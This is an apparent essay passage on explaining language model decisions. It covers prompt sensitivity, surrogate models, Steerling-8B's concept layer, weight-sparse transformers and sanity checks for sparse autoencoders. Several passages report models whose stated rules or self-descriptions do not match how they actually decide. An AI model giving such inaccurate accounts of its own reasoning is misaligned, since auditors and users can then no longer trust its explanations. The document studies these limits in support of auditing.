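The judge still can't see or set how much the added fact counts. When Zhang and colleagues appended an unverified hint to each row-classification request, the hint changed 5% of Kev-27B's decisions and 34% of Llama-3.3-70B's. Repeating the identical request changed fewer than 1% for either model. In a points system, the judge can give a rumour zero points. The judge can also tell a language model in the prompt to give the rumour no weight, but has to run the model with and without the rumour to find out whether it affected the decision.

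The worry about typing errors needs a similar revision, because a clerk who fills in every field correctly may still affect the outcome through the layout. Zhang and colleagues tested seven models, and each changed between 32% and 43% of its row decisions under at least one rewrite that kept all the information, such as reordering the columns. (Chance accounts for part of the highest figure, GPT-6 Luna's, because that model changed 13% of its decisions when it received the same request twice.) Overall accuracy often barely changed, so an organisation that monitored only accuracy could miss the changed decisions.

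### What holds for any explanation

Approximations of language models also err, sometimes by much more than the 10% in Rudin's example. Garnelo and Czarnecki searched for a classical model to reproduce Claude's predictions. The best one matched 91.6% of them on tables with two columns, but on the ordinary datasets the best of 252 candidates matched only 64.8%. A surrogate that is wrong about a third of the time isn't much use as an explanation. These figures don't measure the errors of sparse autoencoders and replacement models, which work on a network's internals, but those methods also leave investigators with a second model to debug.

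The results with two columns show that even high agreement isn't enough. A method that blends the influence of many labelled points agreed with Claude in 91.6% of cases, and one that copies the label of the single nearest point agreed in 91.0%. These scores give little reason to believe that Claude uses either method. This is an example of non-identifiability, where incompatible explanations fit the available evidence about equally well. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026) argues that two models can also predict a phenomenon perfectly while only one shares its structure, so even a faithful account of a model may be a false account of the phenomenon. This applies to readable models too. Singh and Castillo note that similarly accurate models can give the same inmate different predictions, and they propose using the lowest score.

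An explanation can also be true but useless. Moshkovitz and colleagues describe a saliency map that correctly marks a breast lesion the radiologist had already found. The map doesn't show risk factors or what to do next. For language models, the missing information may not be in the case file. When Zhang and colleagues listed the permitted answers in reverse order, a version of GPT-6 Luna built for such decisions changed 23% of its classifications, and at least 92% of the changes were to the answer now listed first. An explanation that mentioned only the applicant's income and debts would omit the order of the answers, which decided the outcome in some cases.

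The model can now produce a plausible story itself, in fluent prose and with almost no effort. Garnelo and Czarnecki asked Claude to state the rule it had used on 20 simple two-column tasks. In 14 of them, the stated rule did not fit the data. In ten of those, the predictions were also wrong, so a bad rule might have produced them, which makes these cases weak evidence about faithfulness. In the other four, the predictions were largely right, so the stated rule can't have produced them.

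AlMarri and colleagues found a milder mismatch. Gemma-2-9B's written answer was that a high debt-to-income ratio counts against repayment, but its SHAP values suggested that high ratios raised its estimates of repayment. SHAP is unreliable for the reasons Bilodeau and colleagues gave, and the question was about the effect of debt in general, not about Gemma's own decision. The case shows that a model's general statements about lending may differ from how it scores loans, which is a good reason to test them.

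Models designed to be interpretable can also mislead. *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (2024) notes that researchers later found that many such designs, including attention, give unfaithful explanations.

### Would a perfect explanation replace the model?

Rudin claims that a perfect explanation would make the model unnecessary. It follows that if no readable model can do a language model's work, no readable account can reproduce everything the language model does. This part of the argument is sound. Rao shows that for functions whose output changes at a limited rate, the length of an accurate explanation can grow exponentially with the number of inputs. The result concerns whole classes of functions and doesn't give a length for any particular network, but a prompt of several thousand tokens has many inputs.

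*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) describes the resulting dilemma, in which a complete explanation is as opaque as the model and a simplified one is partly false. It answers that scientists routinely learn from idealised models, provided they know where the idealisation departs from the truth. This condition is hard to meet, because people often turn to an explanation when they don't know what the model is doing.

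A better response to the dilemma is to reject the assumption, made in both halves, that an explanation stands in for the whole model. Rao makes this assumption by defining an explanation as a function with the same kinds of inputs and outputs as the model. But people often want the answer to a single question, and that answer can be exact without standing in for the model.

Suppose a lender's model adds up 1,000 terms,

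f(x) = −2x₁ + h₂(x₂) + … + h₁₀₀₀(x₁₀₀₀),

where x₁ is the applicant's debt in thousands of dollars, and the lender approves the loan if f(x) is at least 0. An applicant owes $8,000 and her other 999 terms add up to 11. Her score is −16 + 11 = −5, so the lender refuses. Would she have got the loan if she had owed $5,000 and everything else had stayed the same? The change in her score is

(−2 × 5) − (−2 × 8) = 6,

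because the other 999 terms cancel. Her score would have been 1, and the lender would have approved. This answer is completely faithful and takes one sentence. It can't replace the model, since it doesn't give the score of anyone else, even someone with the same debt.

The answer needs a stated scope because it may not hold for other applicants. Suppose the lender ignores debt when an applicant has a guarantor. The answer stays the same for this applicant, who has none, but the same fall in debt would make no difference for someone with a guarantor. Such interactions are common in language models because the effect of one token depends on the others. Someone can still ask whether a model would have recommended refusal if a letter had not mentioned the applicant's nationality, and compare the probability of refusal with and without that detail. The comparison shows the effect of that edit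 on that letter, but not how the network produced the effect or what would happen with a different letter.

An appendix to Rudin's essay contains a similar case. A set of rules may run to several pages and refuse a loan if any of hundreds of conditions holds. An applicant with a recent missed payment and a high share of delinquent accounts needs to see only the condition that mentions those two facts, because it is enough for refusal whatever else is in her record. The reason is short and exact even though the model is long. Nobody can read such a condition off a language model's weights, so a short reason for a language model's output is a hypothesis that someone has to test.

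This affects what the law can reasonably require. Rudin complained that European data-protection law left unclear whether an explanation had to be accurate, complete or faithful. Rao proves that no regulation can secure unrestricted AI capabilities, readable explanations and negligible error at once. A rule that required a correct answer to a stated question would avoid this conflict, because the proof concerns explanations that stand in for a whole model.

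### What secrecy takes away

Publishing a language model's weights lets people experiment on the model, though it doesn't make the model readable the way publishing COMPAS probably would. Anyone with enough computing power can record the model's activations, change one, and see what happens to the output. The critics of the 2010s couldn't do anything like this with COMPAS, which outsiders might not even have been able to run. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* says that such interventions only partly make up for the approximations in post-hoc methods, but they can show that an explanation is wrong.

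When a company sells access to a model but keeps the weights, only its staff and the people it admits can use the weights to check explanations of the model's behavior. Outsiders have many explanations, including whatever the model writes about itself, but few ways to check them. The complaint about secrecy is therefore stronger than it was in 2018.

Zhang and colleagues report that OpenAI does not document how its service for fixed-answer decisions computes its probabilities. They add that closed services may change between versions, so results from a test in October may not apply to the model a customer uses in December.

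### Explaining a decision and auditing a system

A person who has been refused a loan wants to know why and what would change the result. A correct answer about that one case may be enough. Rudin objects to answers such as "you would have qualified with $5,000 less debt" because there may be several changes that would reverse the decision, and the lender doesn't know which would be easiest for the applicant. This objection still applies to language models. If the answer is wrong, the applicant may also spend two years paying off a debt that made no difference to the decision.

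An auditor has to find out how the system treats everyone. Suppose a model rejects 10,000 applicants, 20 of them because their names sound foreign. A method that explains the other 9,980 rejections correctly and these 20 wrongly is 99.8% accurate but useless for finding the discrimination. The errors also may not be random. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025) reports the critics' point that explanations can themselves be biased, which makes bias in the model harder to detect.

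An auditor can tolerate wrong leads. If an explanation suggests that names matter, the auditor can change the name on an application and run the model again, and a false alarm wastes only the time spent on the test. Moshkovitz and colleagues argue that researchers should specify the properties an explanation needs for its intended use, such as robustness for regulatory audits and speed for interactive debugging. An imperfect method may therefore be good enough to help an auditor choose what to test, even though nobody should send its output to an applicant as the reason for a refusal. Clearing a system is much harder, because the auditor has to rule out bad behaviour on inputs that nobody has tried. This is more difficult for a language model, whose users can type anything, than for a lender's model, where the form has a fixed set of fields to vary.

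## Can a capable language model be interpretable by design?

The case for transparent models does not weaken for language models if a transparent one can compete. Guide Labs, an AI company, argues that one can. In February 2026 it released Steerling-8B, a language model with about 8 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The company's announcement, *Steerling-8B* (2026), presented it as the first interpretable model in which any output token can be traced to the input, to concepts people understand and to the training data. *Graphical Design of Interpretable Architectures* (2026), which appeared in August, calls it the largest publicly available language model that is interpretable by design.

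Julius Adebayo, who led the 2018 tests of saliency maps, is co-founder and chief executive of Guide Labs and the last author of its technical paper, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*. In *Interpretable Intelligence* (2024), he argues that work on finished models has produced plausible-looking explanations but no systems that people can reliably steer. Guide Labs sells models that are interpretable by design, and most of the evidence about Steerling comes from the company.

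### A layer of named concepts

Steerling is a variant of the concept bottleneck model, which Koh and colleagues introduced in 2020. Such a network first predicts concepts that its makers chose, then computes its answer from them. A bird classifier might predict whether a bird has a yellow beak and webbed feet, then add up the evidence for each species. Training such a network requires examples labeled with concepts, and nobody had those labels for the trillion or so tokens that a language model learns from.

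Guide Labs used other language models to produce the concept labels. It cut 6.6 million documents into 44 million short passages, and a model from the company Mistral tagged each passage with its topics, tone and purpose. Software sorted the 14 million distinct tags into clusters and discarded the incoherent ones. The Mistral model named the remaining clusters, and merging near-duplicates left 33,732 concepts, such as "academic and commercial publishing". A smaller model then labelled the whole training text.

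To help check the names, annotators judged 100 of the concepts from only the words most typical of the passages with each label. In 55% of responses they found that the words formed a recognisable concept, and in 17% that the words were incoherent or noisy. In a blind comparison covering 34 concepts, they rated the Mistral names 3.98 out of 5 and names written by other people 3.50. The names therefore describe the labelled text fairly well, but this doesn't establish that the finished model uses each concept in the sense its name suggests.

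Steerling's 32 transformer layers turn the text into an activation h at each position, as in other language models. The concept layer then gives every concept a strength between 0 and 1 and multiplies that strength by the concept's direction, a learned list of numbers. Since the named concepts can't cover everything, the layer also has 101,196 unnamed ones, which the model learns on its own during training. The residual is what remains of h after subtracting the weighted directions of all these concepts. In the final version, at most 32 named and 128 unnamed concepts contribute at once.

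The score for a possible token y then splits into

ℓ(y) = Σ_c φ_c(y) + ρ(y), where φ_c(y) = s_c × (K_c · W_y).

Here s_c is the strength of concept c, K_c is its direction, W_y is the list of output weights for token y, and ρ(y) is the residual's contribution.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that activations have only two entries and that h = (4, 3). The token "verdict" has output weights (1, 1), so its score is 4 + 3 = 7. The named concept "criminal law" has strength 0.8 and direction (3, 0), which gives (2.4, 0). An unnamed concept has strength 0.5 and direction (2, 4), which gives (1, 2). The residual is (4, 3) − (2.4, 0) − (1, 2) = (0.6, 1). Multiplying each part by the output weights gives

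7 = 2.4 ("criminal law") + 3.0 (unnamed concept) + 1.6 (residual).

If someone sets the strength of "criminal law" to zero and leaves the other parts alone, the score falls to exactly 4.6.

This exactness is weak evidence for the explanation, because the residual makes the sum correct whatever the concepts are. If the direction for "criminal law" had been an arbitrary (0, 1), its contribution would have been 0.8 and the residual's 3.2, and the total would still have been 7. An appendix to the paper states that with the residual included, the state that reaches the output equals the original h. The quality of the explanation depends on how accurate the concepts' names are and how much of the score the concepts contribute.

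Training pushes on both. Besides the usual penalty for predicting the wrong token, Steerling incurs penalties when its concept strengths disagree with the labels, when its unnamed concepts fail to rebuild what the named ones miss, and when the two sets overlap. A label belongs to a whole passage, so the model combines its strengths s_t at the passage's hidden tokens into

P(concept appears) = 1 − Π_t (1 − s_t).

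Strengths of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 give 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.64. The penalty encourages the model to detect the concept somewhere in the passage, but doesn't specify which token expresses it.

### Five conditions for an explanation

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* calls a model inherently interpretable if its training produces explanations that meet five conditions:

- **Nativeness:** the quantities in the explanation are part of the computation that produces the output.
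- **Agreement:** the explanation predicts how much an intervention will change the output, to within a stated error ξ.
- **Validity:** training has prepared the model for the altered inputs or activations that the intervention creates.
- **Interpretation:** the description of each quantity accurately tells people what it encodes.
- **Coverage:** the explained quantities account for at least a stated fraction ζ of the prediction, and the explanation reports the remainder.

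The paper defines faithfulness as agreement and validity together, which makes faithfulness testable. It argues that standard post-hoc methods guarantee neither, because ordinary training does not optimize a model to support them. For instance, a probe, a small classifier trained to detect a concept in a model's activations, can succeed even if the model never uses that information. A sparse autoencoder may likewise rebuild an activation without finding the directions the model computes with.

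The argument is sound within its limits, but an explanation that lacks a guarantee can still be correct, and researchers can test it by intervening on the model. The five conditions apply to a specified kind of explanation, and the paper explicitly does not claim that people can understand all of Steerling. Because a model's makers choose ξ and ζ, the model could meet the conditions with a large error or low coverage.

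Steerling does best on nativeness and agreement, where the sum is enough to answer the question for edits made at the concept layer. Validity is harder to establish. Steerling was trained to fill in hidden tokens, so it has a trained mask token to stand in for missing text, which most chatbots lack. But its token scores come from integrated gradients, a method that evaluates the model on mixtures of the mask and the real word, and such mixtures never appeared in its training. Replacing the word with the mask and running the model again avoids this problem.

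The model also hadn't been trained at first on edits to its concepts. After the main training run, Guide Labs tried to steer the model by adding a concept's direction to its activations in many layers. About a third of the less common concepts never became active, however strong the steering. The company then briefly trained the model with this steering applied. Afterwards, a language-model judge gave the steered text 1.247 out of 2 for expressing the concept and 1.064 for quality. Describing the concept in the prompt instead had scored 0.908 and 1.588 on the version before this extra training. Steering expressed the concept more strongly but made the text considerably less readable. The exact sum doesn't predict these effects either, because changes to earlier layers pass through the rest of the network.

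### What the concept layer costs

Guide Labs trained families of smaller models with and without the concept layer to test whether interpretability hurts performance more as models grow. Some models predicted the next token, and others filled in hidden tokens, as Steerling does. Each tenfold increase in compute cut the fill-in models' prediction error by about 11% without the layer and 15% with it. For next-token models, the reductions were about 13% without the layer and 15% with it.

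The library has a fixed size, so the layer made up about 89% of the parameters in the smallest model but only about 4% in Steerling. This put the small models at a disadvantage that shrank as they grew, so the faster improvement doesn't show that concepts make a model learn better. A straight-line extrapolation of the small models' trend predicted an error of 2.25 for Steerling, but its actual error was 2.72. A formula that allows for a minimum achievable error predicted 2.61, but the 90% interval for that minimum is wide, from about 0.14 to 2.47.

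The compute budgets the paper lists for the models with concepts run from 10^19 to about 3 × 10^20 arithmetic operations, a factor of 31, although it describes the study as covering three orders of magnitude. Steerling used about 250 times more compute than the largest of these budgets. The results are good evidence that the disadvantage of using concepts doesn't grow quickly over the range tested, and weaker evidence about models much larger than Steerling.

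The paper also reports that the models became easier to interpret with scale. For example, the concepts' share of the token scores rose, and the tokens each concept favoured matched its name better. In Steerling, that share was 0.876, slightly below the forecast of 0.915, and the match between tokens and names scored 3.77 out of 5, against a forecast of 3.87. The Mistral model that named the concepts also judged this match, so an independent judge would make the result more convincing.

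Steerling was trained on about 1.35 trillion tokens. The first 1.2 trillion took 320 GPUs about 21 days, or roughly 161,000 GPU-hours. Steerling averaged 51.6% on seven benchmarks, while six open models of similar size, which used 2 to 16 times as much compute, averaged 57.8%. The gap is about six percentage points, which the paper reports as about 10%. Steerling beat LLaMA 2 and an early DeepSeek model but trailed the best of the six, OLMo 2, by nearly 16 points.

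The gap widened after Steerling was trained to follow instructions. It averaged 33.6% on a different set of six benchmarks, compared with 45.4% for five peers. Before that stage, it had solved only 8.5% of the problems in HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises. Differences in data and compute may explain much of this, since Guide Labs acknowledges that its main training text contained too little mathematics and code. The comparison is with other developers' models, so it can't separate those differences from any loss caused by the concept layer. Comparing Steerling with a model trained on the same data without the layer would isolate the layer's effect.

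Steerling doesn't yet match ordinary models at general-purpose work, so Rudin's proposed ban would not rule out using ordinary models for that work. The models it was compared with are also small, so Steerling would still be far from the frontier even if it matched them. Guide Labs has shown that a model with a readable final layer can generate text fluently and with moderate capability, which makes it harder for developers to dismiss the idea without trying it.

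### What the concepts leave out

The concept layer is readable, but the 32 layers below it are as opaque as those of any other transformer. Suppose a model refuses a loan and the strongest contributions come from "credit risk" and "formal correspondence". These concepts describe what the activation was about when the model produced its words. They don't show whether the refusal arose in an earlier layer because of the applicant's debts or her nationality. Most concepts in the library are passage topics, which are poorly suited to recording such a step.

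Concept leakage is also a problem: a concept can carry information not described by its name. In the paper's example, a concept named "sports" also encodes gender. The concept's contribution to the score would still be numerically correct, and switching it off would have the predicted effect, but an auditor looking for discrimination would see only "sports". Guide Labs limits leakage by feeding the correct labels into the concept layer for part of the training, then phases this out so that the model can work without them. Guide Labs' measure of overlap between named and unnamed concepts rose from 1.546 to 2.863 during instruction training. The measure doesn't detect leakage directly, but the rise shows that later training can undo some of the separation achieved earlier.

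The figure of 0.876 includes unnamed concepts, so it doesn't mean that people can name 87.6% of the reasons for a token. In the "verdict" example above, the two concepts together supply 77% of the score, but "criminal law" alone supplies only 34%. The residual, which makes up the remaining 12% or so in Steerling, can still decide the answer. If "approve" scores 7.0, including 0.8 from the residual, and "refuse" scores 6.8 with nothing from it, "refuse" would score higher without the residual.

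The residual also seems to improve the model's capability. When Guide Labs trained a smaller model without one, its predictions came entirely from the concepts by construction, but its accuracy levelled off at about 31% instead of 36% on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the sensible ending to a passage, where guessing gets 25%. Guide Labs kept the residual in Steerling, so it did trade some interpretability for capability.

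A LessWrong post about the release, *Steerling-8B*, objects that training on concept labels could make a model look interpretable without the concepts having any causal effect on its decisions. This is too strong, because changing a concept's strength does change the token scores. But the objection does apply to the layers below, where the network might learn to display the expected concepts while reaching its decisions by other means.

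The one outside test of Steerling's concepts considered here was discouraging, though hard to interpret. In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave the model 132 dangerous medical cases written by a physician, and it recognised the danger in 47. Switching off the 20 concepts most associated with each type of danger corrected 17 of the 85 missed cases but made the model miss 25 of the 47 it had recognised. Switching off random concepts corrected 26 and caused 29 new misses, and the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.84).

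These numbers look close to chance. If the model flagged 36% of cases at random, asking it again would correct about 36% of its misses and spoil about 64% of its successes. The random edits corrected 31% and spoiled 62%. Basu and colleagues also found that 99.92% of concept strengths were below 0.01, so switching concepts off often changed almost nothing. They scored the answers by searching for keywords, and describe the library as medical, although only about 8% of its concepts concern medicine. The test shows that concept edits did not help a model that could barely do the task, but it does not show whether they would help a more competent one.

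### Models made mostly of zeros

Researchers at OpenAI have tried to make the inside of the network readable as well. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues trained small transformers on Python code while forcing most of the weights, the constants that connect parts of the network, to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each part of a sparse network has few connections, so people have fewer paths to follow.

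They tested the models on 20 simple choices, such as whether to close quoted text with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, they removed parts of the network by fixing each at its average value, until they had the smallest circuit that still performed well. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with similar prediction error.

The circuit for quotation marks has 12 parts and nine connections. One neuron detects an opening mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. An attention head then finds the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the text, where the model needs it. Another circuit measures how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal from the opening brackets over all the preceding text. Gao and colleagues inferred that a very long list would dilute the average and make the model close the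 brackets wrongly. The model did make this mistake, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. Because the explanation predicted a failure nobody had seen, it is much better supported than if it were only plausible.

*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights can be explained individually, far more than in ordinary models. It also counts the zeros as trivially interpretable, which raises the total without explaining more of what the model does.

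Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as ordinary models of similar ability, both to train and to run. If that ratio held at Steerling's level, the main training run would take between 16 million and 161 million processor-hours instead of 161,000. Gao and colleagues could not keep the models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and they think such models are unlikely ever to reach the frontier. A researcher also needed about a day to work out each of the three circuits by hand, for tasks far simpler than assessing a loan application.

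One proposal is instead to use sparse models to study ordinary ones. In early experiments, researchers trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with additional layers that translate activations between the two. When they changed the sparse model's representation of the opening quotation mark from double to single and translated that change into the ordinary model's activations, the ordinary model became much more likely to close with a single mark. A sparse model used this way is a surrogate for the ordinary one and may reach the same answers in a different way.

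## Do sparse autoencoders pass the sanity checks?

Most language models in use are ordinary dense networks, so researchers have to interpret them after training. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) have been among the most popular tools for this since about 2023. In 2025 and 2026, researchers tested SAEs with sanity checks like those used for saliency maps, randomising either the language model or the SAE.

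### Training an SAE and naming its features

A single neuron in a language model often responds to several unrelated things, so reading neurons one at a time rarely works. The usual explanation, called superposition, is that the network gives each concept its own direction in activation space, and can fit in more concepts than it has neurons because only a few are present at any token. If that is right, an activation x is a sum of a few directions from a long list, and a sparse autoencoder (SAE) is meant to recover that list.

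The encoder turns x into a list of strengths z, one per feature and mostly zero. The decoder then adds up the features' directions in those proportions:

z = f(W_enc x + b_enc), x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec.

Here f sets small or negative values to zero, and each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature. Training adjusts the weights W and the offsets b to minimise

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ_j |z_j|,

averaged over millions of activations. The first term penalises errors in the reconstruction x̂, and the second penalises the use of features. Newer designs control the number of active features in other ways. TopK keeps only the k largest strengths at each token, BatchTopK does the same across a batch of tokens, and JumpReLU learns a threshold for each feature. In one typical setup, for Google's small model Gemma-2-2B, an activation has 2,304 numbers and the dictionary has 73,728 features, of which about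 160 are active at once.

There are too many features to label by hand, so researchers use another language model. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o-mini reads up to 15 passages that activate a feature most strongly and writes a short description, such as "math expressions". A separate copy then reads the description and 100 other passages, half of which activate the feature, and predicts which ones do. The interpretability score is the share it gets right, so guessing would score about 0.5. EleutherAI's *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* points out that this score mixes the clarity of the feature with the quality of its description, so a clear feature can score low if it is described badly.

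An SAE is a post-hoc surrogate, but it has to reproduce thousands of the model's intermediate values, whereas researchers fitted the COMPAS surrogates only to the final scores. Researchers can also replace x with x̂, run the remaining layers and check whether the predictions stay about the same, which rules out many bad explanations. But the loss above doesn't include what later layers do with x, so it doesn't distinguish the directions the model computes with from others that give an equally low loss.

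### SAEs on random networks

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied the control from the saliency tests to Pythia, a family of open language models. They trained SAEs on models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of the same models with random weights. In some copies, they redrew every weight from noise with the same mean and variance as the original weights. In others, they kept the trained embeddings (the table that gives each token its initial list of numbers) and redrew only the remaining weights. A third kind of copy was the model from before any training. As a negative control, they fed the trained model fresh noise in place of each token, so that even repeated tokens had different inputs.

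To score 100 features from each SAE, a language model judged whether the tokens marked in a passage matched the feature's description. On the largest Pythia model, the scores for trained and random networks overlapped, while the negative control scored near chance. Trained and random networks differed more in the smallest models, and earlier work on one-layer transformers had also found that such scores could distinguish the two. For larger models, though, the average interpretability score fails the check much as guided backpropagation did.

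The features themselves were not the same. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens, using the entropy

H = −Σ_t p_t log₂ p_t,

where p_t is the share of the feature's activation that falls on token t. A feature that activates only on "bank" has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that activates equally on eight different tokens has 3 bits. In trained models the entropy rose from layer to layer, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract things. In random models it was generally lower and did not rise in this way. Entropy can't serve as a measure of abstraction by itself, because the negative control also had high entropy: a feature that responds to noise lands on all sorts of tokens.

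It is possible that the SAEs were describing the random networks correctly. Text is already sparse, in the sense that a word such as "serendipitous" hardly ever appears. Suppose the input to a layer is x = Dz plus a little noise, where z lists the few things present in the text and D gives their directions. A layer that multiplies x by random weights W produces

Wx = (WD)z + noise,

which is built from the same few things with new directions. An SAE that finds a feature for semicolons in a random network may therefore be quite right that the activation carries information about semicolons. Heap and colleagues also found signs in small simulations that random networks can add sparse structure of their own, and they leave open which effect matters more.

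This reading resembles Yona and Greenfeld's point about digits on a black background. It defends the SAE's accuracy, but not the way people use the scores. People usually train an SAE on a chatbot to find out what the chatbot learned to do, and a random network has learned nothing. A high average score could come entirely from patterns in the text. Heap and colleagues leave open that SAEs find more in trained models, and they cite chess research in which SAEs extracted far more from trained networks than from random ones. Chess may be a better test, because a useful concept such as a knight fork need not correspond to any rare pattern in the input.

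### SAEs with random parts

Korznikov and colleagues randomised the SAE instead of the model. They began with artificial data, for which they knew the true features. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and built each artificial activation from about 20 of them. They gave the SAEs 3,200 features and a target of 20 active at once. Someone training an SAE on a real model would have to guess both numbers.

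They measured reconstruction by explained variance, which is 1 for a perfect copy and 0 for always guessing the average activation. To check whether an SAE had found a true direction, they took the cosine of the angle between that direction and the nearest SAE feature, where 1 means the same direction and 0 a right angle. In the simpler setting, all 3,200 directions were equally common. TopK recovered 99.9% of them, while the other three designs recovered almost none, although they explained about 67% of the variance. BatchTopK had a feature with a cosine above 0.8 for only three directions. TopK's success shows that the data contained enough information to recover the directions, so the other designs or their training caused the failures.

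In the more realistic setting, some directions appeared in about one sample in 16 and others in about three in a million. All four designs explained 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the directions, while BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka (which uses nested dictionaries) recovered 7–9%. The directions they recovered were almost entirely the most common ones. This is worrying for anyone who hopes to use an SAE to find rare and dangerous behavior, because an SAE can reconstruct its input well without learning rare concepts.

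These simulations treat every direction as independent, but concepts in real text are correlated. On a separate artificial benchmark with correlated features, TopK again did best, with an average best cosine of 0.64 at 20 active features, compared with 0.31 to 0.44 for the others. But this advantage may be limited to artificial data. On a real model, a TopK SAE with random parts performed about as well relative to a fully trained TopK SAE as the other designs did in the same comparison.

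For real activations nobody knows the true directions, so Korznikov and colleagues handicapped the SAEs and looked at whether their scores fell:

- **Frozen decoder:** each feature keeps the random direction it started with, and only the encoder learns.
- **Frozen encoder:** the patterns that activate each feature stay random, and training sets only the thresholds and the decoder.
- **Soft-frozen decoder:** directions can move, but each must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting direction.

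The table gives the results for BatchTopK at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. Probing here means using the strength of a single feature to classify texts, for example by topic or language.

| SAE | Explained variance | Probing accuracy | Editing score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

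Korznikov and colleagues report that the baselines match trained SAEs on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), probing (0.69 against 0.72) and editing (0.73 against 0.72). No single baseline achieves all three scores. The editing score comes from the soft-frozen SAE, and the probing score comes from the frozen decoder.

The soft-frozen SAE is also much less random than its name suggests. Its cosine limit of 0.8 lets each direction turn by up to 37 degrees. If d is the starting direction and u is any direction at right angles to it, training can reach 0.8d + 0.6u, which has a cosine of 0.6 with u. Two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 1/√2304 ≈ 0.02, so training can give a soft-frozen feature a cosine with a concept's direction roughly 30 times larger than chance would. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of any random start lying within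 37 degrees of a given direction is below 10⁻³¹⁵. That rules out a full match with most concepts, but a partial match may be enough, especially since the encoder is free to learn. When they tightened the limit to 0.95, or about 18 degrees, explained variance fell to 0.691 and the editing score only to 0.681, so training can achieve a lot with quite small movements.

The fully frozen SAEs did clearly worse on reconstruction, and the gap on editing is larger than the raw scores suggest. In the editing test, researchers take the features active on "Paris", replace some of them with values from "Tokyo", and check whether the model now places Paris in Japan while still saying that people there speak French. The score averages success at changing the target fact and success at leaving the others alone, so an edit that did nothing would score about 0.5. The frozen decoder scored 0.554, barely above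 that level, while the trained SAE scored 0.720. At the other two sites tested, a later layer of Gemma and a layer of Llama-3-8B, even the trained SAEs scored only 0.51 to 0.53, which leaves little room for any baseline to look worse.

About 30% of features from the frozen encoder scored above 0.7 on interpretability, even though the text that activated them depended on random weights. The trained SAE did better, averaging 0.90, but enough of the frozen encoder's features scored well that a handful of attractive examples is worthless as evidence.

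The probing result is weak evidence about SAEs because the test is too noisy to detect a gap that small. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, ran the standard tests repeatedly on one SAE with different random seeds. Two single runs of one-feature probing had to differ by about 0.035 for the difference to be meaningful, but the gap between the trained SAE and the frozen decoder was 0.029. A version of the test with 113 datasets instead of five lowered that threshold to 0.004. Chanin also found that two other common tests gave lower scores the longer an SAE trained, so an untrained SAE would score best on them.

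Across the models, layers and designs, trained SAEs did beat the frozen versions by a statistically significant margin in all 30 comparisons on reconstruction, 21 of 30 on probing and 20 of 30 on editing. Korznikov and colleagues describe their work as a critique of how researchers evaluate SAEs rather than of SAEs themselves, and their data support that narrower claim. An interpretability score of 0.9 is hard to judge without a frozen SAE's score on the same test.

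### Would another SAE find the same features?

If an SAE recovers concepts that the model uses, a second SAE should recover them too. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs on the same activations in the same order and changed only the random starting weights. They paired the features of two SAEs as closely as possible, once by encoder weights and once by decoder weights. They counted a feature as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. The SAEs shared 42% of about 32,000 features on a Pythia model with 160 million parameters, and 30% of 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B. Among nine SAEs trained on the Pythia model, about 35% of the features in each had no match in any of the other eight.

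Unshared features were less interpretable on average, but some were clear. One activated on abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865. Its counterpart in the other SAE had something to do with short groups of characters inside longer, often foreign, words. Someone who had trained only the second SAE might never have found the citation feature. Older ReLU designs and SAEs trained for longer were more consistent, while larger dictionaries were less consistent. This is another case of non-identifiability, and Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives a useful way of dividing up the activations, not a complete list of the model's features.

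*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) reports that the features which reappear from run to run carry most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction, while unstable ones matter less and tend to respond to rare surface patterns. The unstable features also fall within the same small regions of activation space each time, so different runs can describe the same region with different features. Pooling features from several runs produced more consistent dictionaries without hurting reconstruction. The disagreement between SAEs is therefore less arbitrary than the 30% figure suggests. But an auditor who wants to name and monitor one feature still has a problem, because a feature in an unstable region may be one of many equally good choices.

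The standard scores do not show whether two SAEs have learned the same features. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compares SAEs trained on smaller amounts of data with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. With 5 million tokens, reconstruction was already close to the reference, but for one design on Gemma-2-2B only 2% of the features strictly matched the reference's. With 50 million tokens, 29% did. Interpretability scores sometimes got worse with more data. Ghosh and colleagues also prove that two such SAEs will converge on the same features if, among other conditions, only one dictionary of features is optimal for the training objective, ignoring feature order. If several dictionaries are equally good, more data cannot determine which one an SAE learns.

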